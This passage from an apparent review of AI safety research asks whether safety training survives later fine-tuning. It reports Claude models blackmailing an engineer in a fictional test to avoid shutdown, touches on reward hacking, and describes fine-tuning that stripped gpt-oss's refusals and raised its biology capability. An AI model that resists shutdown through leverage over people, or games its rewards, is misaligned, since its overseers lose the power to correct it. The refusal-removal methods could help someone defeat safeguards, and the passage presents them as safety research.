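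The results suggest that some effects of midtraining survive reasoning post-training, although OpenAI concludes that they tend to disappear. On the questions most like the documents, the lesson survived a large amount of reinforcement learning, but there was no consistent benefit in situations that looked different. The models may have lost the benefit in those situations during reinforcement learning, or they may never have had it. Testing them in conversation before reinforcement learning would have helped to tell which, but a model at that stage may not follow instructions well enough to be tested.

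### Model Spec Midtraining

The most encouraging result comes from Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The method trains the base model on many synthetic documents about the spec and the values behind it, then fine-tunes it on examples of the desired behaviour. Anthropic has used related documents about a constitution in its work on Claude.

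Baines and colleagues tested the released models and tried to reproduce the method. The test measures how often a model misbehaves while acting as an agent, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the original paper reported a rate of 68% before any of this training, 48% after fine-tuning alone and 5% after both midtraining and fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues measured 67%, 48% and 3%. Midtraining made less difference for the newer Qwen3-32B, because fine-tuning alone had already cut the rate to 14%.

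They then replaced some of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec. The rates for Qwen2.5, in models they trained themselves, were as follows:

| Examples that violate the spec | Fine-tuning alone | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |
| 20% | – | 67% |

With 2% bad examples, midtraining still cut the rate by 34 points, compared with 38 points without them. The Charter documents did much worse against the same share of conflicting examples, likely because the other 98% were neutral in that experiment, whereas here they openly supported the spec. Even so, adding the 2% of bad examples raised the rate fivefold, and 20% cancelled the whole effect. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

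The original paper had reported a flatter curve, which made the method look more robust. That curve started at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad examples, according to Baines and colleagues, so the model had little room to get worse. However, another chart in the original paper gave 5% for the same condition.

A second experiment concerned how the method works. The researchers fine-tuned models to like cream cheese. Beforehand, some had read documents that linked this taste to affordable products, and others had read documents that linked it to American ones. If the documents change what a model learns from the fine-tuning, the first group should come to favour cheap things in general and the second American things. But the documents could also produce these preferences by themselves. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculated, for a trait *T*,

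$$\Delta = \big(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{documents only}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that also receives the fine-tuning, and the second is their effect on a model that does not. A positive Δ means that the documents and the fine-tuning have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest effect for the affordability trait showed none for the America trait. The documents can therefore change how a model generalises from its fine-tuning, but not reliably in models of this size.

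### Testing volume and elasticity

If the volume explanation is right, more documents should make a lesson harder to remove. Baines and colleagues varied the amount widely enough to test this. The table shows how often models with Charter documents made the Charter's choice, and what the control models did with the same conflicting examples.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Neutral examples only | With 2% Coin examples | Control with 2% Coin examples |
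|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 million | 18% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 48% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million (earlier recipe) | 84% | 15% | 4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% | – |

More documents strengthened the preference when nothing opposed it, but barely increased its resistance to opposition. In the largest model, the final rate stayed between 13% and 17% as the documents increased from 20 million tokens to 1 billion. The last increase was partly repetition, because the largest set of Charter documents held only about 250 million tokens. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but a strong effect of volume would have been hard to miss.

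These amounts are large for midtraining but tiny compared with pretraining. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 1 billion tokens would be about 0.016% of the total, less than the 0.03% estimated earlier for its ordinary safety training. The elasticity theorem concerns the ratio between pretraining data and alignment data, and that ratio is probably unfavourable in every row of the table. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a developer can achieve durability with a bigger midtraining run, but it does not show what would happen if Charter documents made up 1% of all of a model's training data.

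Only Tice and colleagues came near that range. Documents about good AI behaviour had effects that were more stable under post-training when they made up 1% of all tokens than when a tenth as many were added late. That would be expected if a larger volume of documents made the effects last, but the final scores were nearly the same. Documents about bad AI behaviour left no lasting harm even at 1% of tokens, contrary to that explanation.

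When the number of documents is very small, by contrast, their effect does seem to disappear with later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. They compared it with a model trained on a similar number of questions and compassionate answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the document-trained model scored 77% and the other 40%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both models scored 52%.

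The advantage vanished because the first model got worse and the second got better. The second model probably improved more from learning to answer questions well than from becoming more compassionate. The first model had also read about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so its early lead is weak evidence that documents work better than conversations. But the effect of about 5 million tokens of documents clearly did not survive a short course of unrelated training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because their model learned to follow instructions before it read the documents. The hundredfold difference in the number of tokens is at least as plausible an explanation.

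Elasticity does not explain the loss of the Charter lesson, because it predicts that the model would drift back to its earlier behaviour and stop there. A control model that had never read about the Charter followed it 37% of the time after neutral fine-tuning, but 164 conflicting examples took the Charter model down to 13%. It fell below the starting point because it was learning from the new examples, as happens in ordinary fine-tuning without any pull from pretraining. The harmful fine-tuning by Qi and colleagues had a similar result, with Llama-2 ending at a higher attack success rate than its base model.

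Testing directly whether the volume of documents matters at the scale of pretraining would now take fairly little compute, because Tice and colleagues have released their models. These include versions trained on the same kind of documents throughout training, in midtraining only, and at the very end. Fine-tuning each version on neutral examples mixed with a small share of conflicting ones would show whether the effects of 5.5 billion tokens spread over a whole training run last any better than those of 500 million tokens added late.

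## What released and production models show

The experiments that changed pretraining used language models with at most about 7 billion parameters and far less data than a commercial model receives. Companies that train larger models have published some evidence from systems that people use, but they leave out many of the details needed to test the competing explanations.

### gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. The larger has 117 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The card doesn't give the filtering criteria or the amount removed.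 A companion paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Before the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. An extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, brought its refusals close to zero, while its scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, held up. As in the small models, more post-training removed the refusals that post-training had taught. The researchers did not set out to measure how little training would have removed them.

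The biology fine-tuning also trained the model on expert material and on using a web browser. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but remained below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The comparison with other models came out as follows:

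- OpenAI's o3, a closed model tested without its refusals, did better on every internal biology test except one, where the fine-tuned model led by a point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about level.
- Among open-weight models, the fine-tuned model was generally the most capable, but often by little. It beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those.
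- In cybersecurity the extra training hardly helped, and no model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It would have reached the same conclusion about the model's capability whether the filter had worked well or the model was too weak anyway. The filter's contribution is even harder to judge because the model had a browser. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that a filtered model can readily use facts that someone supplies.

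OpenAI did not release a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, so Wallace and colleagues used the nearest substitute, o4-mini. This closed model had similar scores on general tests, but OpenAI had not reduced its biology data in the same way. After removing both models' refusals, they expected o4-mini to do better in biology. When it did not, they concluded that halving gpt-oss's biology data had no substantial effect.

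Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggest that the details of a filter may matter a great deal. The result contrasts with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. But it is weak evidence against filtering, because o4-mini is a separate model and could differ from gpt-oss in many other ways that affect performance on biology. The comparison also tests the halved datasets more than the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data went through that filter too, and if it did, the comparison does not test the filter at all. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing a subject, since a fact that appears in many documents will usually survive.

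Another reason the study doesn't test the filter's durability is that Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, which is a poor way to teach a model a large body of missing facts. They acknowledge that further pretraining on the removed documents might make the model more capable, but they did not try it. O'Brien and colleagues made essentially that attack on their own filtered models.

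### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without documents that a classifier had judged harmful. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They report the loss as a share of the score above chance (25%):

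$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

Scores on general knowledge, natural science, programming, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly at this setting of the filter.

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the score above chance on the biology questions. The two results are similar in kind, but the Anthropic model started only 9 points above chance, compared with 28 for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. Both Anthropic models scored well below the 46% that a model can get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so WMDP may be a poor measure of what models at this level know. Chen and colleagues describe the size of their models only as "medium".

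Their work also suggests that a filter's effect depends on its details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check documents that a small, specially trained classifier had already flagged. The combined filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions, while the small classifier alone lowered it. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Readers can therefore infer little about a filter's effect from a developer's announcement that it used one, until someone trains a model on the filtered data.

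Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, and they leave the question of resistance to fine-tuning to future work. They present the filter as an experiment, not as a description of how Anthropic trains its commercial Claude models.

### Constitution documents in Claude

Anthropic says it uses synthetic documents in production. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

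To change those expectations, they trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They also included stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were based on the blackmail test, and then gave the model a short round of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This counts as midtraining here because the documents came after the main pretraining run.

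The researchers also compared several kinds of example conversation, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on each and averaging its misbehaviour over three scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
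| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same good behaviour, but those that gave reasons worked much better. The result was similar when the researchers gave each model the same number of conversations. This is some of the best support for the narrowness explanation, and it comes from a large commercial model. But "shallow" here means that good behaviour fails to spread to new situations. The table does not show whether behaviour learned from examples with reasons is harder to undo.

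A model can also misbehave less on a test because it was trained on similar scenarios, without becoming safer in general. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of the documents lasts. They took four versions of a model in the Haiku class, Anthropic's small models, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The advantage from the documents persisted while the models' behaviour continued to improve. An earlier experiment at Anthropic similarly found that training on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task) changed a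 model's behaviour in ways that often lasted through further training.

However, the reinforcement learning in the Haiku experiment used tasks chosen to make the models more harmless. The documents had the same aim, so this was a much easier test than training on unrelated or harmful data. OpenAI's midtraining study and the stress tests by Baines and colleagues were harder in this respect and found less lasting benefit, although Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of frontier companies. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

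Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests and similar tests. It changed other parts of the safety training at the same time, so the score cannot be credited to the documents alone. It also has no systematic evidence on how the methods work as models get larger.

### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues surveyed the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025, choosing one family per organisation.

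| Model families | Account of safety measures in the training data | Reported tests of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | A section | None |
| gpt-oss | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano, Phi-4 | A paragraph | None |
| Qwen3, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA, GLM-4.5 | None | None |

The six families with an account of data filtering may not all have filtered their pretraining data, because some of the descriptions concern midtraining or post-training. No developer of the ten families reports training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do things they don't report, so the table measures disclosure rather than safety.

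OpenAI was also unusually open about gpt-oss in letting SecureBio, an independent researcher and the AI evaluation non-profit METR review its fine-tuning method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Outside checks matter because developers of safeguards tend to be too optimistic. Papers often report that a defence withstands thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences that other teams have attacked lasted only several hundred steps.

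Among the 2026 releases, Apertus 1.5 is the most open about its data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a group of Swiss public institutions, which publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. The data rules the paper emphasises concern copyright, privacy and websites that refuse crawlers. The charter of the models' values guides training only after pretraining. Before release, the team tested versions without refusals on requests about weapons. The resulting recipes looked realistic but were insufficient and contained nothing beyond what the web offers. As with gpt-oss, this is evidence of the models' limits, not of a durable safeguard. The open data may be more useful, because outsiders can search it for hazardous documents and see what a filter would have removed.

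Policy advice goes further than this evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights, based on recent studies of models pretrained on filtered data. It also warns that nobody has established which documents produce which abilities, and advises developers to combine filtering with other safeguards.

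Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities will also become outdated quickly. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1 and reported that it scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.3% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo was far behind on a benchmark of scientific work, and neither result concerns weapons. But the argument for releasing gpt-oss relied on a comparison with the models of 2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

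### Why the control is missing

Evidence from released models is valuable because it is realistic. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest models in the pretraining experiments, and it went through full commercial post-training. Its refusals still disappeared, which makes it hard to argue that safety training is fragile only in small research models.

There is much less evidence about the cause, partly because controlled comparisons can take so much compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, about 135 times as much as one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and training a second version on unfiltered data would have taken roughly as long again. Kutasov and colleagues could run a controlled comparison because they added their documents late in training, so the models with and without them could start from the same base. Controlled evidence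 from commercial models is therefore likely to be skewed towards late interventions, which take less compute to study, and none of it compares the same safety data placed early and late.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. OpenAI could publish how much its filter removed, and could train gpt-oss on the removed documents to see how quickly its knowledge of biology improves. Anthropic already has pairs of models that differ only in the filter, and could fine-tune both on the removed documents to see how long the difference lasts.
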